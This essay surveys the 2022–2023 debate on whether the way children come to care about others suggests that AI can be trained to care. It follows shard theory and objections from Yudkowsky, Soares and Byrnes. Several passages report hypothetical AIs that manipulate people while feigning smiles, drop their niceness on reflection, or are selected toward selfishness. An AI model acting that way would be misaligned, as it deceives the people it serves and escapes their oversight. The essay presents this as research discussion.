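# Human value formation as evidence that AI can be trained to care: the debate of 2022–2023

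## The older argument from social animals, and the terms of the dispute

Human value formation is the process by which people come to want things, from food and comfort to a friend's recovery or a stranger's safety. In 2022 and 2023 a small group of AI researchers, chiefly Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, took this process as encouraging evidence about AI. They argued that simple inborn rewards and a social upbringing are enough to make most people care about someone besides themselves, so engineers might be able to train an AI to care too. Other researchers disputed nearly every step of the argument, mostly in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites.

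Caring here means wanting another's welfare for its own sake. A shopkeeper who is polite so that customers come back may or may not also care about them. Alignment is the wider aim of getting an AI system to want and do what its makers, or humanity, would want of it. An AI that cared about people would be a good part of the way to alignment, though it could still be badly wrong about what they need.

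### Kindness as something evolution keeps finding

People hoped for kind machines long before Pope and Turner, and the earlier case ran through evolution. It goes roughly like this:

1. Cooperation, and something like empathy, evolved separately in several lineages of social animals.
2. Lineages that arrive separately at the same trait were probably solving the same problem, so intelligent minds that live in groups will tend toward cooperation and empathy.
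3. Advanced AIs will be intelligent and will deal constantly with people and with one another, so they may tend the same way.

The evidence from animals is stronger for helping behaviour than for feeling. For example, biologists can count the meals one vampire bat gives another far more easily than they can show that it feels anything for the other bat.

The second step is plausible because sharing often benefits the sharer. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom 2024) describes four foragers of roughly equal skill, one pair generous and the other stingy. In each pair, one forager comes home with a big haul and the other finds nothing. The generous forager shares and her partner lives, while the stingy one keeps everything and her partner starves. When the luck reverses, the generous forager eats from her partner's haul, but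 the stingy one has nobody left to ask and dies. Sharing helps because surplus meat is worth much less to the person who has it than to someone who has none. Real hunting is uncertain enough for this to matter. By a count Vallstrom cites, Hadza hunters of large game succeeded about once in 37 hunting days in the wet season.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, applied the idea to machines in *Ethics for Machines* (2000). He compared moral codes to grammars, in that people are born ready to learn one and their culture supplies the details. He argued that social animals often face situations where each individual's best move is bad for the group, and that groups prospered when their members followed rules against their own immediate interest. He expected robots smarter than people to get around any special instruction to treat humans well, so he wanted to give them a universal ethics that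 would be as valuable to them as to us. In a later book chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he made the evolutionary claim conditional, writing that if AIs lived in the same environment as humans, they "would ultimately evolve a similar morality".

*Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (Waser, 2008) called ethics an "attractor", a state that a system settles into once it gets close enough. The argument still has defenders. Vallstrom revised his paper in November 2026, and a recent forum post, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, treats cooperation as the default and a murderous AI as a pathological exception.

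Even if all three steps hold, they lead only to cooperation, which is less than caring. Vallstrom's generous foragers would do just as well if they shared out of calculation. According to Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Joshua Fox called such good behaviour instrumental benevolence. It depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, which is why Hall and Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, both conceded that the pressure to reciprocate might vanish between minds of very unequal ability. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, also considered two other routes from intelligence to kindness: a lasting benevolent disposition, and valuing human welfare in itself. They concluded that a highly intelligent AI was unlikely to take either unless somebody deliberately designed it to.

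The standard objection to the third step is that selection pressures produced kindness in animals, and an AI has no such history. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, listed the main pressures in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). An animal can gain by helping a partner it will meet again, by earning a reputation as a helper, by helping its relatives, or by belonging to a group of cooperators that outcompetes other groups. Hendrycks argued that many of these pressures would not improve relations between humans and AIs and could even backfire. Helping relatives is the clearest example, because an AI's nearest relatives would be other AIs.

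Vallstrom answers by taking "evolution" broadly. If AIs vary, copy themselves and compete, they have a selective history, which should push them toward cooperation as it did the foragers. Hendrycks also expects selection to act on AIs, but he thinks it will favour selfish ones. So an evolutionary history alone doesn't settle whether AIs would become cooperative or selfish.

The standard reply also applies to vices, though its users don't always draw that conclusion. An article from Human Progress traces selfishness and aggression to Darwinian evolution too, not to intelligence as such, so a machine without that history would lack the inherited vices as well as the inherited virtues. Hall had already seen that this is less comforting than it sounds, because any agent with goals of its own has a use for resources that others also want, and can recognize this without animal instincts.

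### Yudkowsky's two essays

The best-known version of the standard reply is in two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

The title of *Detached Lever Fallacy*, from 2008, comes from a half-remembered television episode. A spaceship captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. The episode overlooks that the lever only controlled machinery on the alien ship. Yudkowsky thought people make this mistake constantly, because they see the lever move while the machinery behind it stays hidden and never changes.

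Yudkowsky applied this to a proposal he had often heard, that a kind AI could come from raising it like a child, with loving and occasionally strict parents. An animal that grows a thick coat only when the weather turns cold needs genes for growing fur, and further genes for sensing cold and connecting the sensor to the fur, so the conditional response takes more genetic machinery than growing a coat in all weather would. On his view, a child who grows up kind because its parents were kind likewise depends on inherited machinery for responding to them that way. Children also don't simply copy their surroundings. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages end up speaking a true language, with a grammar that none of the adults had given them. A machine without the inherited equipment would not respond to the same loving home. His example was an AI whose only goal is to maximize the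 number of paperclips in the universe, which would keep that goal even if it were raised with love.

Parts of this argument are out of date. Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing an AI's reactions line by line, whereas developers now get most of a system's behaviour by training it on enormous amounts of human text and then on feedback. I think his central point, that the effect of an upbringing depends on who or what is being brought up, still holds for any learner.

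The essay leaves open how much inherited machinery kindness needs. Growing a winter coat relies on its own dedicated sensors, whereas people learn to drive even though evolution built nothing for driving in particular. If kindness is like growing a coat, the recipe for it is long and mostly hidden. Pope and Turner would favor the view that it is more like driving, in which case a few simple rewards and a general ability to learn might be enough.

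In *Sympathetic Minds*, from January 2009, Yudkowsky asked where fellow feeling comes from. He separated empathy, which is predicting another mind by making your own brain behave like it, from sympathy, which is smiling when the other person smiles and hurting when they hurt. He suggested that empathy evolved first, as a tool for prediction, and that sympathy was then a short step for evolution, useful with children and siblings before it was useful with allies. A vampire bat's urge to feed its friends covers only food, whereas an animal that winces whenever its friends wince will help them in many ways and will have more friends to call on.

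Yudkowsky argued that an AI would need neither. It could model a person as it models anything else, as a complicated object it could manipulate, and display a smile whenever that was useful. He allowed that sympathy might exist in a significant fraction of intelligent alien species that had evolved. So he had little objection to the first two steps of the older argument, but he objected to extending them to an AI, which had not evolved.

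However, the AI in this essay is an expected utility maximizer, an agent that picks whichever action scores best on a fixed measure of what it wants. Yudkowsky distinguished such agents from ones that learn by reinforcement, and he attributed happiness to the reinforcement learners. The newer argument is about minds that learn from reward, so his case against sympathy in a maximizer does not obviously apply to them.

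### Reward, learning and fitness

In this debate, a reward is a signal that makes the thoughts and actions leading up to it more likely to recur in similar situations. If a toddler opens a blue tin and enjoys the biscuit inside, she is more likely to head for the tin the next day. A signal can be a reward without being a goal she has in mind, as long as it changes what she is likely to do next.

Credit assignment is the process that decides which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. Suppose the toddler says "please" while tugging on her father's sleeve, and he hands her a biscuit. He meant to reward the word, but her brain may strengthen the tugging instead, or both, and he can't tell which until he sees what she does at the next meal. Much of the later dispute is about this problem on a larger scale, such as what exactly is strengthened when a child helps a friend and feels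 good afterwards.

Within-lifetime learning happens in one brain between birth and death, as opposed to genetic change over generations. A baby who grows up in Leeds learns English, but with the same genes would have learned Japanese in Osaka.

Inclusive genetic fitness is how well an organism spreads its genes, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A childless woman who helps her sister raise a larger family adds to her own fitness, because her nieces and nephews carry some of the same genes. A child inherits half of a parent's genes, and a niece shares about a quarter of her aunt's through their common ancestors, so by this measure two nieces count for as much as one child, though hardly any aunt has ever calculated this.

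### What a process selects for and what a mind wants

The whole dispute depends on the distinction in that last example between what a training process selects for and what the resulting mind wants. These can differ. Schools select pupils for exam marks, but among the pupils with top marks, one loves chemistry, another wants to please her parents, and a third wants never to open a textbook again after the exams. The examiner sees three identical grades, and the differences show only when the exams stop.

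Evolution worked on humans in a similar way. Ancestors who liked sweet, ripe fruit left more descendants, so people today like sweet things, even now that sugar is cheap and plentiful. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave another example in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022). Selection favoured parental love because it spread genes, but parents would probably still love their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes.

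Yudkowsky had made this gap into a warning about AI in June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Item 16 concerns the loss function, the score that measures how far an AI's output falls from what its trainers asked for. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve that score. Yudkowsky rejected the common assumption that enough training will make the system want whatever the score measures. Training hard on an exact loss function, he wrote, does not make the AI represent that function internally and keep pursuing it in new surroundings. His evidence was human history: "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". They invented contraception even though natural selection had applied that one simple criterion for an immense stretch of time.

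Yudkowsky also used the same example in items 15 and 21. In item 15 he pointed out that people kept the goal of reproduction when they took up farming, but that much later a burst of technology and self-reflection undid many of the old assumptions at once. In item 21 he drew the general conclusion that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will.

Item 16 is hard to fault as a refutation of the idea that you get exactly the goal you train for, and Yudkowsky aimed it at proposals that assume "perfect inner alignment". It is much weaker as a forecast of what an AI will want instead. Selection for fitness gave humans a taste for sugar, but also affection for adopted children and worry about strangers, and nobody could have predicted any of these from the fitness criterion. Yudkowsky also called evolution "the only case we know about" in which such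 a process had produced a general intelligence with goals of its own. Pope and Turner answered that every human childhood is another case, and a better one for judging how AI training will turn out.

### The people and the main texts

Quintin Pope was a doctoral student in computer science when he and Alex Turner began publishing the new argument. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, had researched why AI systems might seek power, and he wrote most of the argument's technical parts. Soares became its most persistent critic on whether an AI would develop human-like kindness at all and whether that kindness would last. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies how the brain's motivation systems might inform AI design, shares Pope and Turner's interest in reward but holds that empathy needs specific evolved machinery. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that Pope and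 Turner had underrated how much genes shape people's values.

The main texts appeared in this order:

- **June 2022:** Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin*.
- **July 2022:** Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, begin a series of posts on how simple rewards grow into human values. An early one is "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment".
- **August and September 2022:** The series continues with Pope's "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI" and the joint post "The shard theory of human values".
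- **October 2022:** Soares publishes *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* and "Niceness is unnatural". Miller publishes his critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics.
- **April 2023:** Pope returns to the comparison with evolution in "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn".
- **October 2024:** Byrnes publishes *Against empathy-by-default*.

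## Why childhood, not evolution, was offered as the evidence

Turner argued for using childhood as evidence in "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment", published in July 2022. It recommends taking whatever part of the alignment problem worries you and asking how people deal with it, a habit Turner credited to Pope. In the case of caring, some people help each other and want to, and something in their brains made them that way between birth and adulthood. This happens in every generation and can be observed, so there must be a true explanation that researchers can look for.

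Turner's main example was diamonds. Alignment researchers had long discussed how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a toy goal they picked because it is easy to define chemically (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others). Their proposals relied on idealized programs with unlimited computing power. Turner couldn't see what evidence had led anyone to consider such programs, and compared this to a friend suggesting an exact latitude and longitude for your lost phone. Some people, by contrast, already care about diamonds. A commenter objected that nobody wants diamonds as chemists define them, and that the demand comes from deceptive marketing. Turner replied that he had introspected and felt weakly attracted to the idea of owning some. The commenter was partly right, because someone who wants a diamond usually wants a stone in a ring. The example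 shows that a brain can attach a desire to something in the world, but not that it can attach the desire to the exact thing a designer had in mind.

Turner also imagined an alien who says its people have solved alignment. They built computers out of protein, gave them crude rewards, such as a circuit that responds to a certain carbohydrate, and trained them. Some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien can't remember the details and won't promise that the method works on smarter computers, but it leaves a few billion of them for inspection. Turner thought many researchers should then make it their top priority to work out how the aliens got that far.

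He wanted to understand the process of human value formation well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, and then to adjust the process so that the AI would press green buttons instead. He did not want to rely on the argument that alignment works for dogs and people and so will probably work for something a bit smarter. He granted that brains might be too messy to learn from, though he thought the evidence for that was weak.

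One reader compared the post's title to saying that nuclear forces provide an untapped wealth of energy. That is true, but the energy remains untapped because nobody has found a good way to extract it. A defender of the post replied that people had at least tried hard to harness nuclear forces, whereas alignment researchers had mostly listed the differences between people and AIs and moved on. This lack of effort was a good reason to start studying people, but it wasn't evidence about what researchers would find.

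### The second bullet

Pope had come to the idea earlier in 2022, when a LessWrong user asked people how they had changed their minds over the past year. Pope answered that he had become a lot more optimistic about alignment in the previous two weeks. His reasoning concerned inner alignment, the match between what a training process scores and the goals the trained system ends up with. People lack this match in two ways. They aim neither at inclusive genetic fitness nor at the most reward they could get from their own reward circuitry, the inborn brain circuits that determine when reward is given. For example, most people would refuse to press a button that flooded their brain with reward but killed someone they loved.

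Alignment researchers usually treat such a mismatch as the danger. Pope pointed out that it is also "the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values". He proposed that researchers ask which mismatches lead to values people would find acceptable, instead of trying to prevent them all.

Joe Collman, another LessWrong user, was suspicious because, he said, nothing had aimed at human values and the process just happened to produce them. He compared the process to a gun that has fired one bullet. It can probably fire another, but he wouldn't expect the second bullet to hit the first.

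Turner agreed that evolving AIs would mostly fail to produce human values. But he thought the process that mattered was the human reward system, which produces values anew in each child. He and Pope wanted a theory of which parts of a child's learning mattered, so that engineers could copy only those parts instead of evolving AIs and hoping to get human values by luck. Turner also doubted that the formation of human values was very fragile. He imagined a version of you who grew up with the inner rewards for small fluffy animals and spiders swapped. He guessed that the two of you would mostly get along, and could agree to have bunnies in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another.

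Billions of people have formed values while growing up, and those values are fairly similar. However, people share most of their reward circuitry, so they all learned in nearly the same way, and an AI would learn differently. Collman also asked what an AI would care about if human learning were copied successfully. Human learning makes humans care about humans, so the same process might make AIs care about AIs, and people could then hope for little better than life as pets.

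### What evolution adjusts and what learning adjusts

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (August 2022), Pope challenged Yudkowsky's use of human history. He accepted that people don't pursue genetic fitness, but argued that this is weak evidence about AI because evolution never acted directly on anyone's values.

His central argument is that a person's own makeup and life "screen off" the influence of evolution. One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second useless for prediction. If you know exactly what went into a soup and how long it simmered, you can't predict its taste any better by learning who wrote the recipe. Likewise, if you knew a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings in full, you couldn't predict their values any better by learning the history of natural selection.

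Evolution also searches at two levels. Natural selection changes which genes are common, the genes build a brain that can learn, and learning shapes what the person thinks and wants, so selection affects thoughts only indirectly. AI training has no such middle layer, because the training algorithm directly adjusts the numbers that produce the AI's thinking, much as experience adjusts the connections in a child's brain. Matt He, commenting under Pope's post, suggested comparing the genome to the settings that engineers choose before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment.

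The screening-off argument is sound, but evolution still contributes through reward circuitry, which it built and which is on the list of things you need to know. A commenter called Flow illustrated this with a snake that has human intelligence, grows up in human society and takes chemistry classes. Pope had given evolution only 4% of the weight in his estimates, so Flow asked whether the snake would turn out 96% aligned with humanity. Pope replied that his 4% measured how much evolution should count as evidence about AI, not how much of human values comes from genes. Without human-like reward circuitry, he said, the snake would probably learn to value very different things. Flow answered that, in that case, evolution had made all the difference.

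An AI is in the snake's position because it has no reward circuitry until its developers supply some. Another critic of Pope's argument said that finding the right rewards for an AI would be much more like evolution than childhood. Pope answered that developers could learn a reward from people's judgements, train on the judgements directly, or start from a language model. Developers now do all three. Although this gives them far more foresight than natural selection had, they still have to search for good rewards.

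### Five reasons to look at children

Pope gave five reasons for preferring childhood as evidence, the first being that AI training resembles human learning. Besides the missing middle layer, he pointed to size. The human genome has about three billion letters, while a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections and the largest language models had hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers by 2022. Experience with neural networks suggests that size strongly affects how a system learns, so he thought it better to compare large systems with other large systems.

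He also argued that there is more evidence from people. The human species evolved once, whereas billions of people have grown up, each with slightly different reward circuitry and a different life. But these people all share the same basic design, so they provide a lot of evidence about how that design develops under different conditions and very little about other designs. Counting evolution as a single case may also be too harsh. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, pointed out that evolution shaped the values of other animals too, though he noted that humans may be the only known general, reflective intelligence.

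Pope partly anticipated the problem with the recipe. He granted that human learning covers only a tiny region of the possible ways to build a mind, but argued that the single evolution of humans covers even less. Some years later, a commenter called wolajacy disagreed, arguing that people differ little in ability compared with the gap between ants and humans, and that evolution worked across that whole gap. On this view, we may learn more from evolution than from comparing people about what happens when one mind is far more capable than another.

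The fourth reason was that people can observe childhood directly. Nobody knows exactly which pressures made people so intelligent, and researchers can't observe the ancestors who might settle the question, but anyone can watch a toddler learn to share. This seems right, although watching the toddler won't show which circuit gave the reward, and researchers aren't allowed to raise a child with altered reward circuitry to find out.

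Pope put the most emphasis on his last reason, that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness. Selection can only favour a trait that varies, and no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so ancestral humans could not vary in how much they wanted it. Turner had made the same point to him in terms of reward. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, it can't strengthen a thought that nobody has. Children, by contrast, form concepts of lollipops and of other people early, and can come to value them.

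This is the best of the five arguments because it explains the failure Yudkowsky pointed to, instead of only offering evidence to outweigh it. Natural selection failed to make people value a concept they lacked, which is only weak evidence of how hard it is to make a mind value a concept it has. But having the concept isn't enough, because credit assignment may strengthen something else, such as the toddler's tug on the sleeve.

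Other critics of the comparison argue nearly the opposite, that evolution did succeed. *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that the rise of human intelligence was a success when judged by genetic fitness. It reasons that if minds commonly became too intelligent to reproduce, archaeologists should have found traces of clever species that died out that way, such as the ruins of cities built by elephants' ancestors. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes dogs as a better comparison, because breeders selected them for good behaviour in the settings where they actually lived. *The evolution argument sucks*, a LessWrong post from 2026, adds that most people do want a future full of people much like themselves. These claims are compatible with Pope's, since a species can be numerous without any of its members wanting genetic fitness. But they don't resolve Yudkowsky's warning, which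 was about what individual minds end up wanting and not about how many of them there are.

### Easy targets

In the comments under Pope's post, two readers argued over whether human learning is a hopeful example. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, suggested using a looser standard than fitness and asking whether people learn the things that helped spread genes in ancestral conditions, such as cooperation, sex, fear of death and a taste for sugar and fat. By that standard, people seem pretty well aligned.

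Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on the forums for many years, drew the gloomier lesson that if alignment is too hard, researchers should aim lower until they find a target that is easy enough. Evolution had found targets that were easy enough and, until birth control and processed food arrived, good enough. But it had millions or billions of training runs, and there was little chance that a bad one would cause a global catastrophe.

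Belrose replied that fitness is unusually hard to teach because feedback on it is rare and much of it would come after death. People get feedback on food, love and revenge many times in a life, so a mind can fairly reliably learn to want them. She concluded that evolution suggests alignment should be easy. Dai then brought up Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who cares about the enormous number of future lives humanity might fail to bring about. It is hard to see what feedback in his own life could have taught him to care about them. Belrose attributed this concern to culture. She said people needed thousands of years of passing on ideas before anyone had the concept of a long future they might affect. Developers could give an AI such goals, she argued, by training it to imitate the human thinking that leads to them.

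Some kinds of caring for others fit one side of this exchange, and some fit the other. A girl who comforts her brother sees his face change within seconds, and she will have thousands of chances to do it again. Nobody gets such quick and frequent feedback about strangers on another continent or people who don't exist yet. If Belrose is right, it should be fairly easy to train an AI to be kind to the person it is talking to, but its concern for everyone else would depend heavily on what it had absorbed from human writing.

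Dai also asked how an AI could learn to value doing what is right, or good philosophy, when philosophers can't agree on what these are. Nobody in the thread answered. The question is awkward for Pope's argument that people mostly value things that are easy to form concepts of, because these concepts are not easy to form.

### Sixty percent and four percent

Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting how an AI's goals will relate to its training. He gave evolution about 4% and everything else about 36%, including economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and machine-learning results. He described the estimate as not very deeply considered, and in a comment making much the same argument he gave 66%, 4% and 30%. He later noted that his weights had moved "quite a lot" toward machine-learning results because he had learned more about the theory of deep learning.

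That move makes both childhood and evolution less important as evidence. *The evolution argument sucks* illustrates the general point with war casualties. The average over all past wars is nearly worthless for estimating the casualties in a particular war once you have direct evidence about that war. The post argues that broad analogies may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now train AIs and see how they behave in new situations. One commenter on the post still thought childhood was a better comparison than evolution, because a brain and a language model both start out partly random, learn by prediction and reward, and take in a great deal of language. The same commenter considered experiments on language models better evidence than either.

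### Soares, Byrnes and the two arguments

The argument from childhood was easy to mistake for the older argument from evolution. In October 2022 Soares opened *Niceness is unnatural* by summarizing the optimists' view. They say that superintelligences come out of a training process, and that a young mind surrounded by other agents and rewarded for playing nicely may have few ways to grow up other than nice. He included among these optimists the advocates of shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how values grow from simple rewards. Yet the first of his four replies went back to the ancestral environment. He argued that people are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children, and that other traits, such as a reputation for honesty, could have brought the same advantage without kindness.

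Byrnes agreed with him that letting AIs evolve in a world where cooperation is rewarded would be a bad way to get nice AIs. But he didn't think this was part of shard theory, and he pointed out that its proponents had published a post called "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI". When they talked about humans, they meant learning within one lifetime. Outsiders came to describe the theory the same way. In June 2023 the podcast AXRP (2023), which interviews AI safety researchers, introduced it as a perspective on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

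Byrnes defended Pope and Turner's question more than their answer. He thought inborn drives give most people their social instincts, and he was spending about 80% of his time studying how those drives work. He hoped for a science that could use an AI's drives and training environment to predict what it would come to want. But he thought copying the human drives exactly would almost certainly be a very bad plan, partly because they might work only in a human body that grows at human speed in a human family.

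The two arguments need different things to be true:

| | Kindness evolved in social animals | Children learn to care |
|---|---|---|
| **What shapes the mind** | Selection among many individuals over generations | Learning in one brain during one life |
| **What an AI would have to share** | A history of competition in which cooperators did better | Rewards and experiences that do the work of a child's, and a way of learning that responds to them similarly |
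| **What would count against it** | Evidence that selection among AIs favours selfish ones | Evidence that caring needs inborn machinery an AI would lack, or that similar training fails to produce it |

Byrnes's correction answers only Soares's argument from human ancestors. Soares also argued that an AI with a different kind of mind would learn something else from the same training, and that it might discard its niceness when it reflected on its values. Both objections apply equally to learning within a lifetime.

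### Ten bits

People vary widely in how much they care about others. Critics often took this to show that humans are a poor model for AI, but Pope thought it was a reason for optimism. In the comments on "Humans provide an untapped wealth", he calculated that the most aligned person in 1,000 is only ten bits of selection away from the median.

Each bit of selection halves the group. If you start with 1,000 people and repeatedly keep the more aligned half, about one person remains after ten halvings, because 2^10 is 1,024. (Strictly, the figure is 9.97 bits, measured from a random draw rather than from the median.) Pope reasoned that if so little selection makes a large difference, whatever produces alignment in people can't already be near its limit, or people would hardly differ.

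The arithmetic is fine, but bits measure how rare a person is, not how much more they care. If men average 175 cm in height with a standard deviation of 7 cm, ten bits of selection for height gets you a man of about 197 cm, and ten more bits, enough to find the tallest in a million, add only about 12 cm. But ten bits of selection for wealth among American households gets you a household with hundreds of times the median wealth. We can't tell from Pope's figure whether caring is distributed more like height or wealth.

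The supply of people runs out quickly too. About 33 halvings reduce eight billion people to one, and that person still has a human brain and human reward circuitry. Whoever does the picking would also need a test that separates the kindest people from those who are best at seeming kind. Pope wanted to find out what makes the kindest people kind and then strengthen it, rather than build an AI by picking people. But ten bits of selection can't show how much it can be strengthened.

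### Birds and planes

Another commenter objected to the new argument on the grounds that an AI lacks animals' evolutionary history, which was already the standard objection to the older argument. The commenter also called any plan that relies on empathy hopelessly naive. Turner replied that by this reasoning planes couldn't work, because they never faced evolutionary pressure to fly. Pope added that no bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics of bird flight also apply to machines that can lift far more.

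The reply defeats the objection as the commenter stated it. Someone building a plane needs to know how wings hold a bird up, but can ignore how they evolved. But people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built a plane. They could see from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but not that flapping was the wrong part to copy. Wilbur Wright got a useful hint from birds, which roll by changing the angle of their wingtips. He worked out how to make a machine do the same while idly twisting a long inner-tube box in his bicycle shop.

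Human caring likewise proves that a physical learning system can come to want another's welfare, so any argument that learning could never produce caring must be wrong somewhere. It doesn't prove that caring will appear in a system with different rewards, or that engineers can find the right rewards in time. It also doesn't show that the result is reliable, since some people care about almost nobody.

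It is also weaker evidence about minds far more powerful than the people they are supposed to care about. One commenter observed that humans are roughly equal in power, that they treat animals badly, and that someone who had held total power since birth would probably not be very aligned with others. Others replied that parents have far more power than their children and often love them, and that some people, including a vegan in the thread, care deeply about animals. These examples show that people can care about those with much less power, but most people who love their dogs still eat pigs. Pope argued that until researchers understand why some people come to care about animals, they can't say whether a similar process could make AIs care about humans. He was criticizing pessimists, but his argument also limits what optimists can claim.

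## How simple rewards were said to grow into caring

In an early post of the 2022 series, Turner argued that evolution was very unlikely to have built a circuit that rewards people for thinking about their families, because genes can't contain instructions for finding the right thought in a brain. He had previously pictured something like this circuit himself. He and Pope now needed another explanation of why most people care about their families, and shard theory was their attempt at one.

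### Finding "my family" in a brain

Turner imagined engineers who want an AI to value trees. They might let it learn a world model (a picture of how things are and what will happen next) and attach a program that counts the trees in that model. But they would have to write the program before training, when the AI has no concept of a tree. Training would create the concept somewhere among the network's many adjustable numbers, in a form nobody can predict.

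Evolution faced the same problem with children. Turner thought that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does much of our learning and thinking, probably starts out largely random. If so, a girl's concept of her family forms in an unpredictable place, and her genes can't specify a circuit that fires when she thinks about her brother but not when she thinks about the bus. This claim is called information inaccessibility. Turner drew the same conclusion about thoughts of death, cheating on a partner and other people's status.

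Genes can make use of sensory signals, though. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a crude detector for cute faces that triggers reward. A smile detector could work the same way. It would probably respond to a photograph of a smiling baby, but not to a real baby smiling in the next room.

Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

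1. Finding learned concepts is a solvable problem for AI, and genes solved it in people.
2. Genes solved it in some way that engineers can't copy.
3. Genes can't directly reach most of the interesting things that people think about.

He argued for the third, and thought that either the first or the third would matter enormously for alignment. If the first is true, a working method exists and engineers can look for it. If the third is true, people come to love their families without an inborn circuit that checks for thoughts about families, so an AI might not need one either.

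Commenters suggested several ways around the problem. Genes could have the brain store the face it sees most often in early childhood and connect that face to reward. An adopted child would then attach to the adoptive parents rather than the genetic ones, as adopted children do. Another commenter pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing nearby, nearly always its mother, and has learned what she looks like by the time this crude detector stops mattering.

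Turner agreed that genes could do this, but replied that these tricks rely on sight and smell and never locate the concept of a family. That is a fair reply, though it makes his claim narrower than it first sounds. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained that he couldn't tell whether he disagreed with Turner or only with his wording, since people might differ over whether to call a given method roundabout or direct.

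The argument about AI depends more on how many crude detectors caring requires and how carefully evolution had to tune them. Engineers could probably build a smile detector and two or three others. But if people need dozens, each tuned over millions of years, the third option gives engineers much less reason for optimism, even if none of the detectors locates a concept.

Another objection concerned the brain circuits for hunger, fear and mating, which animals had long before they had a cortex. One commenter argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do to the body. A learned thought can then set off an inborn reaction, as when your heart speeds up because you imagine a dangerous-looking man with a weapon. Turner admitted that he should have discussed this, but he still wanted evidence that genes reach abstract concepts this way. The example doesn't quite provide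 it, because the link between weapons and fear could itself be learned.

### People born blind

Perhaps concepts form in more predictable places than Turner assumed. Every child might learn to see edges in one area of the brain, shapes in the next and people a little further along. Genes could then place a detector where the concept of a person usually forms.

Turner answered with the case of people blind from birth. He wrote that their brains are organized so differently that the concept of a person must be somewhere else. A detector in the usual place would miss it, and blind people would lose whatever the detector contributes to caring about others. He saw no sign of such a loss, so he inferred that the detector either doesn't matter much or doesn't exist.

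Brain scans of blind people fit this argument badly. Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo (2020), in *Social cognition in the blind brain*, pooled 17 studies of 212 people who had been blind from birth or soon after. Participants listened to voices, footsteps and stories, or felt plastic casts of faces and hands. These tasks activated parts of the same network that sighted people use when they watch others act, although the activity was more concentrated on the left side. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that blind and sighted people use the same brain regions to think about other people's thoughts. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, taught blind people to recognize simple faces that a device had turned into sounds. The sounds activated an area that responds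 to faces in sighted people.

So the concept of a person may well form in roughly the same region whether or not someone can see. But a brain scan doesn't show which of the vast number of neurons in that region represent a brother and which represent a bus driver. These results undermine Turner's example more than his main claim. They leave open the possibility that genes could attach a reward to the whole region, which would respond to people in general.

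### From 4% to 30%

Turner at first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether a person is thinking about other people. He kept revising his estimates, and after a conversation with Ngo he wrote that there was about an 8% chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought.

On 29 August 2022 he went down to 3%, partly because of an argument the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made in the 1950s. Lehrman objected to calling a chick's pecking innate, because pecking develops from movements the chick already makes inside the egg. He thought the word "innate" stopped people from looking for the rest of the explanation.

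In October 2024 Turner went up to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method he had helped to develop. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that month. Ordinary training can change the numbers throughout a network after each example. With gradient routing, engineers block some of those changes so that the network learns from certain examples only in a part they have chosen. The whole network still helps to produce the answer.

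In one test, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redrew the pictures from them. Cloud and colleagues trained it to represent the digits 0 to 4 in one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 in the other. They then trained a separate network to redraw the pictures from the second half alone. That network could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every lower digit.

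Their second example is closer to Turner's problem. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to one of its internal channels. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that channel included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though the researchers had given those words no special treatment.

So someone who sets up a learning process can decide roughly where a concept will go without knowing how the network will represent it. Genes might do something similar. For example, a crude face detector could direct learning to one patch of cortex whenever a face is in view, and a reward circuit could then respond to activity in that patch. If related ideas gathered there, as they did around California, the patch might also become active when you only think about someone.

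Nobody has shown that genes do this, and Turner wrote only that it seemed possible. He still considered his original claim more likely than not, but by 2024 he put the chance that genes do this at 30%, up from about 3% when he and Pope built shard theory.

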